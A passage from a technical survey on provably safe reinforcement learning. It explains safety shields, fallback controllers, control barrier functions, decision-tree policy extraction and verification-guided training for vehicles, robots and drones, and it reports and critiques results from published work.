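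Some rules also require the shield to keep track of past events. In the water-tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues, one to two litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to one litre a second flows out at any time. The 100-litre tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The game's states therefore record how long ago the valve last moved as well as the water level. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield computed from it blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six. If the level gets too low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds four litres, because three seconds without inflow could drain three. An engineer could find these two limits by hand, but the same procedure works for rules that interact in more complicated ways.

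### Why staying in the safe set is enough

Every state in the safe set has at least one allowed action, because otherwise the computation would have marked the state as dangerous. An allowed action always leads to a state in the safe set, whatever the environment does. So a shielded vehicle that starts in the safe set never leaves it, and because the set contains no crash states, the vehicle never crashes. This argument doesn't depend on the policy, so it holds equally for a well-trained network and for one that picks actions at random.

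A similar argument shows that the shield never interferes with a policy that is safe in every run the model allows. If the shield blocks an action, the environment has some response to that action that leads to a dangerous state. If the computation marked that state in round n, the environment can then force a crash within n further steps, whatever the vehicle does. An unshielded policy that took the blocked action would therefore crash in some run the model allows.

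Alshiekh and colleagues call their shields minimally interfering in this sense. The shield blocks acceleration at v = 1 and d = 3 because the environment could then force a crash, even though the vehicle can still stop in time if no gust comes for two steps. *Follow the STARs* (2025) therefore overstates the condition when it describes shields as intervening if and only if a violation would otherwise be certain.

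Both arguments apply to the model, which may differ from the real environment. If the wind never blows in the real environment, a policy that always accelerates at d = 3 may be safe in practice, but the shield will still block it. The second argument also applies only to shields that rule out violations completely, not to those that allow a small probability of one.

### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

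A pre-shield gives the policy a list of safe actions before it chooses. At v = 1 and d = 3, the list for the vehicle is "brake" and "keep speed". A post-shield lets the policy choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. Both shields use the same safe set and the same proof.

Pre-shielding leaves the final decision to the policy, but the learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that versions of several popular algorithms do, including proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning. A post-shield doesn't require this, so engineers can attach one to a policy that somebody else trained without a shield in mind.

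The designers of a post-shield must choose which safe action to substitute. Any safe action preserves the guarantee, but some may serve the task much better than others. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, list several options: a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the policy values most. Alshiekh and colleagues suggested that the policy should rank the actions so that the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one. If the policy is a network that scores every action and takes the best, this gives the same result as a pre-shield, because the highest-ranked safe action is also the best one left after the unsafe actions are removed.

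If a policy keeps track of its past actions, replacing one of them can make its record wrong. Bloem and colleagues saw this with a bus arbiter, the part of a chip that decides which component may use a shared connection. They introduced a counting error that made the arbiter start a series of transfers too early. The shield blocked the transfers, but the arbiter's counter kept running as if they had begun. The arbiter and the shield were back in sync only after the blocked series would have ended. The safety rule held throughout, but the arbiter started no transfers in the meantime. A recurrent policy could lose track in the same way if it doesn't receive the substituted action as input.

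To limit such disruption, the 2015 method requires the shield to stop deviating from the design within k steps of a violation, and the tool searches for the smallest k that works. If the design violates the rules again within those k steps, the shield keeps enforcing them but no longer limits how far it deviates from the design. For some specifications no finite k is enough, because a single violation can force the shield to deviate from the design forever.

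Both kinds of shield normally have to stay in place after training, because a policy that has always had a shield may never have learned to avoid unsafe actions.

### Specifications with numbers

The vehicle moves in whole cells, so its game has finitely many states, but a real distance sensor might report 1.37 metres. Early shields could handle only true-or-false statements, so engineers had to divide such readings into ranges by hand. Rodríguez and colleagues automated this step for specifications in LTL modulo theories, an extension of linear temporal logic that allows comparisons between numbers.

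In their running example, the environment supplies a whole number x at each step and the policy answers with a whole number y. There are two rules:

- If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9.
- If x is 10 or more, the current y must be no greater than x.

Suppose x is 5 at one step and 10 at the next. The second y must be above 9 because of the earlier x and no greater than 10 because of the current one, so it can only be 10. If the policy proposes 11, the shield replaces it with 10.

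Since x and y can be any whole numbers, the shield's designers can't list all the states. But the specification contains only three comparisons, x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x. The method treats each as true or false and adds a formula that excludes impossible combinations, such as all three being true at once. It also records which combinations the policy can still bring about for each kind of x. The result is a finite game that existing software can solve. At runtime, the shield translates each pair of numbers into true-or-false values and checks whether the game's solution permits them. If the values aren't permitted, a solver finds a number that fits a permitted combination.

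Rodríguez and colleagues prove that a shield exists for the numerical specification exactly when one exists for the translated version. The method works for any kind of arithmetic, including some nonlinear kinds, in which a computer can always settle certain basic questions.

Designers can choose a fast construction or a permissive one, which leaves safe behaviour alone. The fast construction finds a single winning strategy and overrides any output that doesn't match its true-or-false values, even if the output breaks no rule. The permissive construction keeps the whole safe set and interferes less, but takes longer to compute. Simplifying the translation can also cause unnecessary overrides. If x is 0 and the previous x was 15, neither rule limits y, so an output of 2 is harmless, but a shield built from the simplified translation might replace it with −1. The proof that a shield never blocks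 a safe policy therefore applies only if the designers keep both the complete translation and the whole safe set.

Numeric actions also allow smaller corrections, because the solver can look for the safe value nearest to the proposed one. If the safe values run from 6 to 9, a proposal of 4 becomes 6. Named actions such as "left" and "forward" have no built-in distance to compare. On 13 specifications from earlier work, computing a correction took about 0.16 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.56 for the previous method.

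### When no safe action exists

Some specifications are unrealizable, meaning they are impossible to keep. For example, if the vehicle must never stop and never hit the obstacle, it moves at least one cell closer at every step, so a crash is inevitable. The backward computation would mark more and more states as dangerous until no safe states were left. Könighofer and colleagues say that the practical solution is to lower the safety requirements, if that is possible. It helps to know which requirements conflict, and *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) covers how to explain this for specifications that involve numbers.

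*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a realizable shield more formally. A policy that has obeyed the shield so far must always be able to keep obeying it, whatever the environment does next. The paper proves that every non-blocking shield is realizable.

A shield built from a safe set has this property automatically if the system starts inside the set. But many engineers skip the game and instead write a list of rules, then have a solver look for an action that satisfies all of them at each step. For the vehicle, the only rule might be that it must not hit the obstacle on the current step. The solver would then allow the vehicle to accelerate at v = 1 and d = 3. After a gust, the vehicle would be at v = 2 and d = 0, where every action breaks the rule.

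In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) check for such dead ends before deployment. They call a shield "proper" if it can return a safe action for every observation and every state of its own memory. Their main test is a simulated robot that must reach a target without a map of the obstacles. The robot receives 23 lidar readings, and each action is a turn followed by a movement forwards or backwards.

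The collision rules limit how far the robot may turn or move, based on its sensor readings. On their own, these rules made the robot too cautious, and it often swung back and forth until it ran out of time. The team therefore added a rule against loops. The shield stores recent positions and actions, and blocks the robot from taking a similar action again in a similar place. The two sets of rules can conflict. A robot in a tight corner may have only a few moves that avoid the walls, and if it has tried all of them recently, the loop rule blocks every one.

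How often the shield ran out of safe actions depended on the length of the memory and on how coarsely the shield grouped actions. With a memory of 100 steps and the coarsest grouping, it ran out in 336 of 500 episodes. With the same memory and the finest grouping, it never ran out in 500 episodes, but the formal check showed that it still could. As with collision-free trials, 500 episodes without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 0.6%.

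The check tests whether, for every combination of sensor readings and remembered steps, at least one action satisfies the rules. If the rules can refer back to earlier values without limit, no procedure is guaranteed to settle this question. Kim and colleagues therefore restrict the rules to cases where the relevant part of the next state follows from the current state and action. A version that passes the check can't run out of safe actions. They acknowledge that the check may be overly cautious, because it includes situations that the robot could never reach, so the version that failed might have been harmless in practice.

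Passing the check doesn't show that the rules match what their writer intended. Kim and colleagues give a deliberately simplified example of an agent that moves along a line and must not go below zero. The rule is that when the agent's position is below 1, it may not take a step of less than −1. This rule would pass the check because standing still always satisfies it. But an agent at 0.5 can obey the rule, take a step of −1 and end up at −0.5.

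The robot's results support the claim that a shield can protect a faulty policy. Kim and colleagues tested four policies with working sensors and one that received no lidar data at all, each in 500 runs:

| Policy | Collisions without shield | Success without shield | Collisions with full shield | Success with full shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four with lidar | 1–4% | 77–88% | 0% | 80–92% |
| One without lidar | 78% | 22% | 1% | 69% |

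The full shield includes the loop rule and picks the safe turn closest to the one the policy proposed. When the policy was blind, the shield still had the lidar data and made up for most of what the policy was missing. With the collision rules alone, the blind policy had no collisions but succeeded only 40% of the time. The few collisions under the full shield involved obstacles that the lidar missed, and Kim and colleagues say that more sensors would prevent them.

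They also tested four agents that had to cross a version of Particle World without getting too close to one another. The policies had not been trained to keep their distance, and without a shield 35–49% of runs ended in a collision. With a shield, no runs did, and the success rate rose from 53–66% to 93–97%. The shield could observe everything relevant in this test, so nothing was hidden between sensor beams.

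### Tools and the sizes they handle

Könighofer and colleagues explain that solving a safety game takes time proportional to the size of its graph. The graph grows very quickly as vehicles are added. With distances from 0 to 20, the single vehicle has 84 states. Two vehicles, each with its own obstacle, have 84², or 7,056, and five have about 4.2 billion. If the vehicles can't affect one another, engineers can build a separate small shield for each, but interacting vehicles may require solving one game that covers them all.

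The early experiments were small. Alshiekh and colleagues used a desktop computer to build shields for two grid worlds, a simulated car and the water tank, each in two seconds or less. Bloem and colleagues tested their 2015 tool on nine sets of rules for the bus arbiter, none with more than 23 states in its specification. Six took between 0.1 seconds and about four minutes, and the other three ran for over an hour without finishing. Much of the computation went into tracking every behavior that could have been intended after the design made a mistake, which can grow exponentially. The shields for reinforcement learning omit this step.

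Könighofer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the best methods could handle environments with billions of states, though real applications might need far more. Pranger and Könighofer wrote in June 2026 that their own tool, Tempest, is limited to small state spaces because it lists every state individually. The two statements are probably compatible, because engineers can remove everything irrelevant to safety before they compute the shield. For instance, a delivery drone's destination has no effect on whether it can avoid a building.

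*Uppaal Coshy* (2025), a tool from Aalborg University, computes shields for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches. It can also compress a shield to fit on a small embedded computer, but it doesn't yet sample random behaviour systematically.

Pranger and Könighofer argue that a lack of convenient software has limited the use of shields more than any gap in the theory. Reinforcement-learning researchers mostly work in Python, whereas Tempest ran from the command line and produced a table that users had to read into their own programs. Its new Python library, TempestPy, computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and then acts as a pre-shield or post-shield. If no action is safe enough, the pre-shield allows those with the lowest risk.

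TempestPy users still have to supply an environment model and a function that converts the policy's observations into the model's states. For a collection of grid worlds called MiniGridSafe, the software generates the model from the environment, so the two match and no conversion is necessary. Pranger and Könighofer plan to automate the modelling for other simulators, including one for robotics.

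## Expert knowledge as rules, fallback controllers and readable policies

To compute a shield by solving a game, engineers need an environment model that a solver can handle. Often they have only partial knowledge, such as a list of behaviors the robot should avoid or a formula for its stopping distance. They can build this knowledge into the deployed system without solving a game, but they then have to show by other means that the system can't reach a state with no safe way out.

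### Rules written as scenarios

Scenario-based programming, which goes back to work by Werner Damm and David Harel in 2001, builds a program out of many small ones, called scenarios. Each scenario describes one thing the system should do or must not do. At every step, each scenario lists the events it requests, the events it blocks and the events it is waiting for. A central mechanism then picks an event that at least one scenario requests and none blocks, and the scenarios that requested that event or were waiting for it move on to their next stage.

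*Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tank that mixes hot and cold water. When the level is low, one scenario requests three doses of hot water and another three doses of cold. Nothing fixes the order, so all the hot water might come first. An engineer who wants a steadier temperature can add a third scenario that blocks hot and cold in turn so that the doses alternate, without changing the other two.

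Scenarios can act at run time or only during training. *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling* (Katz, 2020) runs them alongside a trained network. If a scenario blocks the network's highest-scoring action, the system takes the next-highest instead. The deployed system therefore obeys every rule at every step, however the training went, unless the rules block all the actions at once. A formal check can look for such deadlocks in advance. But scenarios, like other hand-written rules, don't compute an action's later effects, so the expert has to foresee which actions could lead to a crash later on.

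Yerushalmi and colleagues used a scenario only in training. Their agent was Aurora, a learned program that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. To keep it from taking too much of a shared connection, they wrote a scenario that prohibited a third consecutive increase in the sending rate. If the agent chose a third increase anyway, the increase took effect, but the agent received a penalty of 4.5 in place of its normal reward. Violations fell from 9–11% of steps to about 0.34%, and the agent eventually earned a similar reward on its main task, but it needed about 40,000 epochs of training instead of 3,000. The penalty also had to be tuned, because the agent didn't learn the rule when the penalty was below 2 and had trouble learning the task when it was 10 or more.

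At 0.34%, the agent still breaks the rule once or twice in every 400 steps. *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Based Modeling* (Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues, 2023) also puts the rules into the reward, and describes the resulting agents only as "more likely to adhere" to them.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming* (Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues, 2022) replaced the hand-picked penalty with a constrained Markov decision process. Each blocked action adds 1 to a cost, and the training algorithm adjusts the weight on that cost automatically. The team trained a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot with lidar, to reach a target by moving forward or turning 30 degrees left or right. Ordinary training had produced robots with wasteful habits, so the team wrote a scenario against each one: turning one way and then back, turning more than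 180 degrees in one direction, and turning when the way to a target straight ahead was clear. With all three scenarios, the success rate rose from about 87% to 95%. The habits, which had occurred about 13, 3 and 17 times per episode, almost disappeared.

The team then ran the verifier Marabou on 60 networks trained each way, all with a success rate above 85%:

| Rule | Ordinary training | Training with the rules |
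|---|---|---|
| No turning back and forth | 60 violate it | 22 violate it, 38 proved |
| No turn over 180 degrees | 51 violate it, 9 timed out | 41 proved, 19 timed out |
| No turning when the way is clear | 60 violate it | 9 violate it, 34 proved, 17 timed out |

This is a large improvement, but 22 of the 60 networks could still show a behavior that had almost vanished in simulation. Corsi and colleagues write in their introduction that the policies "strictly adhere" to the rules, but later concede that the method doesn't completely guarantee safety.

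Running the same three scenarios on the deployed robot would close this gap, because the robot could no longer carry out a blocked turn. But after one left turn, the first rule blocks right turns until the robot moves forward, and after six left turns, which make 180 degrees, the second rule blocks left turns as well. The robot can then only drive forward, even if someone has just stepped in front of it. In training, breaking one of these rules brings only a small penalty. To enforce the rules at run time, the engineers would have to find this conflict beforehand and write an exception.

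### Fallback controllers

A simple controller that only brakes is easy to analyse, but it can't drive a vehicle to its destination. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a controller of this kind with a more capable one that nobody can prove safe, and a monitor switches between them. The capable controller can be a learned policy. Engineers also call this arrangement run-time assurance.

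The monitor uses the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the fallback controller alone would keep the system safe. Before the policy acts, the monitor checks whether every possible result of the action lies in this set. If any result falls outside it, the fallback takes over while the system is still in the set and can be kept safe. As with a shield's safe set, a system that starts in the recoverable set never leaves it, whatever the policy does. The proof covers the fallback, the monitor and the model of the vehicle.

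In the single-lane example, suppose the vehicle is at speed 1 with three free cells, and the fallback brakes at every step until the vehicle stops. Accelerating could make a crash unavoidable, so if the policy chooses to accelerate, the monitor hands control to the fallback, which stops the vehicle at once. A shield computed from a game would also block the acceleration, but it would let the policy keep the vehicle at speed 1.

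Engineers have to analyse only the fallback controller here, whereas solving a game means considering every possible strategy. But the monitor may take over earlier than necessary. If the vehicle could also change lanes, it could steer clear of the obstacle from some states where it could not stop in time. A monitor with a braking fallback would treat these states as unsafe and take over before the vehicle reached them.

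The best-known system of this kind in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighter aircraft, which pulls the aircraft up when it is about to fly into the ground. The controller it guards is a human pilot, not a learned policy. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory says that 75% of F-16 fatalities come from controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit describes a trainee it saved who had lost consciousness under high acceleration.

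Before the Air Force adopted Auto GCAS, the laboratory tested it on 103 flights. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic fly-ups in those tests without a failure. If the test conditions were like those in service, the calculation for collision-free trials puts the failure rate below about 0.18% per fly-up with 95% confidence. This is good evidence that a simple fallback can rescue a controller that has stopped working altogether. It is weaker evidence about learned policies, because a faulty policy might trigger the fallback every few seconds and get nothing done, whereas a trained pilot rarely heads for the ground. Auto GCAS also lets the pilot override it, as Defence Blog notes, but a shield that a learned policy could override would lose its guarantee.

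### Control barrier functions

Handing over control completely is a drastic response when a small correction would do. For systems that move continuously, engineers can often calculate the smallest correction with a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state x that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The state stays in the set if h never falls too fast:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

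Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, and a common choice is α(h) = κh for some positive constant κ. The value of h can fall quickly well inside the set, but only slowly near the edge, and it cannot fall at all at the edge, where h = 0. With α(h) = κh, if h starts at h₀ ≥ 0, then h ≥ h₀e^(−κt) at every later time t, so h never becomes negative.

To use this at run time, the designers write the motion as dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)a, where a is the action. If the policy proposes the action p, the system carries out the action a that solves

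minimise ‖a − p‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)a) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The answer is p if p already meets the condition, and otherwise the closest action to p that does. The condition is linear in a, so this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve fast enough for every step.

Suppose a vehicle is d metres from an obstacle, moving towards it at v metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most 4 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/8, so a natural choice is h = d − v²/8, the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. The action a is the acceleration. The distance d shrinks at rate v, and v²/8 changes at rate va/4, so dh/dt = −v − va/4. With κ = 1 per second, the condition becomes

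a ≤ 4(h/v − 1).

At 8 m/s and 16 metres, the stopping distance is 8 metres and h is also 8, so the limit on acceleration is zero. If the policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s², the vehicle holds its speed instead. If the policy outputs braking, the vehicle brakes as instructed. With 10 metres left at the same speed, h is 2 and the vehicle must brake at 3 m/s² or harder. At 8 metres, h is 0 and it must brake at the full 4 m/s². The limit never requires more braking than the vehicle can deliver, so the vehicle can't run out of safe actions. The constant κ sets how early the braking starts. With κ at 0.5, the vehicle would already have to brake at 2 m/s² at 16 metres.

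In this method, the expert's knowledge is the stopping-distance formula, which replaces the backward computation that finds the safe set in a game. If the formula is wrong, the guarantee fails. On a wet road where braking slows the vehicle at only 3 m/s², it needs about 10.7 metres to stop from 8 m/s, so it would hit the obstacle even if it had obeyed the speed limit until it was 10 metres away. Designers can allow for this by assuming the weakest braking they expect. They also need a small margin because a computer updates the action only at intervals.

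Finding h is the harder task. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey and benchmark from the Technical University of Munich, call it far from trivial, especially when obstacles move. Some researchers train a second network to serve as h and must then verify it together with the policy. Others avoid h by planning ahead. At each step, a solver looks for a sequence of actions that starts close to the policy's proposal and ends in a small set of states where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If the solver finds none, the system carries out the rest of the previous plan.

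When designers do have a barrier function, it can also help the agent learn. Krasowski and colleagues describe an experiment in which Richard Cheng and his team trained agents to balance a pendulum and to follow another car. The agents learned faster with the barrier than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Cheng's team also trained a network to predict the barrier's correction, and added the prediction to each action before applying the barrier. The resulting action was often already safe, so they did not need to solve the quadratic program.

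### Replacing, projecting or masking an action

Krasowski and colleagues divide methods that guarantee safety into three types, based on how they handle unsafe actions. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, either picked at random or chosen by a fallback controller. Projection moves it to the nearest safe action, as the quadratic program does. Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses, like a pre-shield.

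Suppose the vehicle at 8 m/s and 16 metres can accelerate at −4 to 4 m/s², and only −4 to 0 is safe. Without a shield, the policy would choose 1 m/s². Replacement with the fallback gives −4, replacement at random gives any value from −4 to 0, and projection gives 0. Masking lets the policy choose only from the safe range.

All of these keep the vehicle safe, but they affect the next decision differently. After a quarter of a second at constant speed, the vehicle is at 14 metres and must now brake by at least 1 m/s². If it had braked fully, it would be at about 14.1 metres and 7 m/s, and could accelerate by up to 0.57 m/s². Krasowski and colleagues noticed in their experiments that projection kept putting the system at the edge of what was safe, so a few unsafe proposals in a row left very few safe actions.

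The benchmark compared the methods on two simulated tasks, keeping a pendulum upright and stabilising a small drone that flies in a vertical plane. It used five learning algorithms with ten training runs each, and gave every method the same safe set so that differences in performance would come only from how each method changed actions. None of the methods let the system become unsafe, whereas the unprotected agents still broke the limits after their training had levelled off.

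On the drone task, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened much less often than projection. Projection also needed a backup because small rounding errors left its solver without a solution. Masking worked well with a short list of actions, but the team had to invent a method for continuous actions, and that method requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range. The vehicle's full range of −4 to 4 is centred on 0, and the only part of its safe range centred on 0 is the value 0 itself, so masking would remove the option of braking.

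Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the safety mechanism intervened improved results further. With this penalty, replacement and projection achieved their best results and fewest interventions, and both outperformed the average unprotected agent. The penalty works much like the one Yerushalmi and colleagues used, except that the system never carries out the unsafe action.

Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement in general, but projection mainly for engineers who already have a barrier function or a planning method. That seems reasonable given their evidence, which is narrow. The drone has only six state variables, and the projection they tested moved actions to the edge of a precomputed safe set. A barrier function tightens its limit gradually as the system nears the edge, which might avoid some of the problems they saw.

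### Turning the network into a decision tree

Rules, fallbacks and barriers leave the network unchanged and correct its output. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, an algorithm that instead trains a decision tree to imitate the network, so that the tree can be used in its place. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about single inputs, such as whether the obstacle is less than five metres away. Each path of answers ends in a leaf that gives an action.

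VIPER first runs the network and records the states it reaches and the actions it takes. It then fits a tree to these records and runs the tree. The tree makes mistakes and ends up in states the network never reached, so VIPER looks up what the network would have done there, adds those examples to the records and fits a new tree. It repeats this many times (80 for the Atari game Pong) and keeps the tree that performs best.

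VIPER also gives more weight to states where the choice of action matters most. It uses the network's own estimates to calculate how much less reward the worst action would earn than the best. In Pong, a wrong move hardly matters while the ball is flying away, but it loses the point when the ball is about to pass the paddle. VIPER played Pong perfectly with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger, an older imitation method, needed 7,967 nodes in the version that counts every wrong action equally.

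Such a tree is far easier to verify than a network. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, and each leaf assigns one action to a box of inputs. To find how much sensor noise it would take to change the tree's decision in a given state, a verifier solves one small linear program for each leaf with a different action. Bastani and colleagues did this in under three seconds per state. On a comparable network, the verifier Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds for four of the five states they tried and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Verifiers have become much faster since, so the gap is probably smaller now, but the number of cases in a tree still grows only with the number of leaves, while in a network it can double with each added unit.

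Bastani and colleagues also applied verification to whole games, using a toy version of Pong in which a single player keeps a ball bouncing off the walls. They extracted a tree of just 31 nodes and wanted to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The player would then never lose, because the same guarantee would apply after each return. The tree had played perfectly in 50 test games, but the solver Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it.

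Because the tree was small, the researchers could see which branch was at fault. They added one question at the top that sends the paddle the right way in that situation, and Z3 then proved that the tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle slightly also worked. Each check took less than five seconds.

These proofs apply to the tree, not to the network it came from, because they rely on the tree's own questions and leaves. VIPER makes the tree agree with the network as far as it can on the states it has recorded, but the two may differ on other states. The original network did not have the fault that Z3 found in the toy Pong tree, but Bastani and colleagues note that they could not tell whether it had others. A developer who wants the benefit of the proof therefore has to deploy the tree instead of the network.

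That can cost some performance, and the method needs suitable inputs. The Pong tree uses seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, and relies on other software to read them correctly from the screen. The tree also grows on harder tasks. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER produced a tree with 9,757 nodes that scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. A verifier could still check its leaves one by one, but a person could no longer read it and spot a faulty branch, as the researchers did in toy Pong.

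## The case for keeping safety inside training

Bastani and colleagues could repair their toy Pong policy because it was a small decision tree and they could see which branch was wrong. Neural networks can rarely be repaired this way. When a verifier finds a fault in one, the counterexample shows where the policy fails, but the engineer still has no safe policy to deploy and has to retrain and hope for a better result. In *Trainify*, Jin, Tian and colleagues argue that faults take more work to fix when they are found after training, and that there is no evidence that repeated retraining and verification makes policies more reliable, since adjusting the weights can have unpredictable effects on the properties being verified.

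Adding a shield after training may not fix the policy either. In the earlier Particle World example, ordinary training produces a policy that takes a shortcut with a small risk of collision instead of the safe route. Suppose engineers then add a shield that blocks any action with a risk of collision, holding the agent still whenever it tries to enter the shortcut. The agent's state doesn't change, so the policy picks the same blocked action at every step. The agent avoids collisions but never reaches its goal, and its return is 0. If it had trained with the shield, it could have learned to take the safe route.

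Milder versions of this happen in real control systems. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which a policy that did not account for its shield kept proposing unsafe actions. The shield's constant overrides made the system oscillate, which engineers call chattering.

### Limiting the expected cost

The usual way to put safety into training is constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises the expected return J(π) while keeping the expected cost J_c(π) at or below a limit d. Many algorithms give the cost a price λ, which is never negative, and maximise

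J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

After each round of training, the algorithm raises λ if the measured cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), a method from 2017, instead estimates how each update would change the cost and picks one that should stay within the limit.

The limit applies to the average crash rate, so a policy can meet it and still crash every time in some rare situation. If that situation becomes common after deployment, the crash rate can rise far above the limit.

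In theory, a cost limit of zero would rule out failures, because costs are never negative and so can't cancel out. But training relies on estimates from the runs sampled so far. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) tested six existing safe-learning methods on five driving and drone tasks, with every limit set to zero. None of the methods was safe from every sampled starting state on any task. On the task of avoiding moving vehicles, they stayed safe from only 88% to 94% of the starting states.

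Failures during training can be far more common. Anderson, Verma and colleagues counted them on ten control tasks in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020). CPO and an ordinary algorithm with a penalty in its reward each broke the safety rule on eight tasks. On the pendulum task, CPO averaged 9,906 violations per training run and the ordinary algorithm averaged 92.

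### Training until the proof succeeds

Some researchers keep safety inside training but also want a proof, so they run a verifier after each training round. Jin and colleagues make verification easier by changing the network's input. Their tool, Trainify, divides the state space into boxes and gives the network the bounds of the current box instead of the exact state, so every state in a box gets the same action.

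A program then works out where each box can lead. In the task Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach the top of the hill on the right. Its position p and velocity v change according to

p′ = p + v and v′ = v + a − 0.0025 cos(3p),

where a is the action. Take the box with p from 0 to 0.2 and v from 0 to 0.02, and suppose the network's action there is 0.001. At the next step p lies between 0 and 0.22, and v between −0.0015 and about 0.019. (The paper prints a different range for v, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The program draws an arrow from this box to every box that overlaps the new range.

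The result is a finite graph, which a model checker can test against safety rules and liveness rules, such as a rule that the car always eventually reaches the top. If a rule fails, the program splits the boxes where it failed, but only along the variables the rule mentions. Training then resumes on the finer boxes, and the loop repeats until every rule holds.

Jin and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network and rule across six standard control tasks, and Trainify produced a verified policy for all 16. They also trained the same networks in the ordinary way and gave them to a separate verifier, Verisig 2.0, which verified eight. Part of the gap is due to Verisig, which couldn't handle the type of rule in six of the other cases. But simulation revealed violations in three of the ordinarily trained cases and in none of Trainify's. Rewards were about the same under both training methods.

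The size of the network hardly affects Trainify's checks, since the program needs only one action per box. When the two hidden layers in Mountain Car grew from 16 units each to 200, the time to check that the car reaches the top rose from 27 seconds to 29. Verisig's time for the ordinary networks rose from 46 seconds to over an hour. The number of boxes is a bigger problem. With ten intervals per variable, four variables give 10,000 boxes and 20 variables give 10²⁰. Trainify also works only if the dynamics are known exactly and involve no randomness.

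In *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) criticise Trainify for using counterexamples only to split boxes, with nothing to discourage the unsafe action itself. Their tool, Reintrainer, measures how far the policy is from satisfying the rule. Suppose the output must be above 0 for every positive input. By testing weaker versions of the rule, the tool might find that the current network provably stays above −5, a gap of 5. After more training, the network might provably stay above −2, a gap of 2.

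Reintrainer uses this gap to set penalties in the reward. The penalty is also larger if the state is deep inside the region where the rule applies, and the calculation gives extra weight to inputs that strongly affect the network's output. Reintrainer spreads the penalty across the violation and the steps that led to it.

Yang and colleagues used the same six tasks with their own rules. Reintrainer's policies satisfied the rules for all seven networks they tested. Trainify's did so for three, and ordinary training also succeeded on those three. Trainify's perfect record in its own paper therefore seems to depend a good deal on the choice of rules. Yang and colleagues also say that Reintrainer significantly outperforms ordinary training in reward, which is too strong. On the pendulum, for example, the averages were −133 and −143, but each had a standard deviation of about 86. The results do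 suggest that the proofs lowered reward little, if at all.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that penalties may not be enough for complicated rules. If the network never learns to satisfy a rule, the loop never produces a verified policy.

### Training for a longer proof

Wu and colleagues set out to prove that a vehicle stays safe for its first K steps. They represent the vehicle's dynamics with a ReLU network, and the policy is also a network. Running the two in turn K times amounts to running one large network, so the verifier α,β-CROWN can compute bounds on where the vehicle might be at each step. Training can then adjust the policy to move these bounds away from the obstacles, just as it does to earn more reward.

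Training begins with a small K and gradually increases it, with extra practice on starting states from which the policy broke the rule or came close. When no single policy is provably safe from every starting state, which is often the case, the method groups the unverified states by type of violation and fine-tunes a copy of the policy for each group. It repeats this until every starting state has a verified policy. The vehicle then uses the one for the state it starts in.

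| Task | Steps proved safe | Longest proof for the six other methods | Average reward | Best reward of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| 2D drone, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| 2D drone, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| 3D drone, fixed obstacles | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

These results are good evidence for involving the verifier in training, since policies trained without it were much harder to verify. The loss of reward was small on three of the tasks, but in lane following the reward was 44% below the best alternative. The proofs also cover only a small part of each 500-step run, from 3% for the 3D drone to 16% for lane following. For the rest, Wu and colleagues rely on testing. They sampled ten million starting states per task and found no violations over the full 500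 steps, which puts the failure rate below about three in ten million with 95% confidence. Both the proofs and the tests apply to the network that stands in for the vehicle.

### A shield that changes during training

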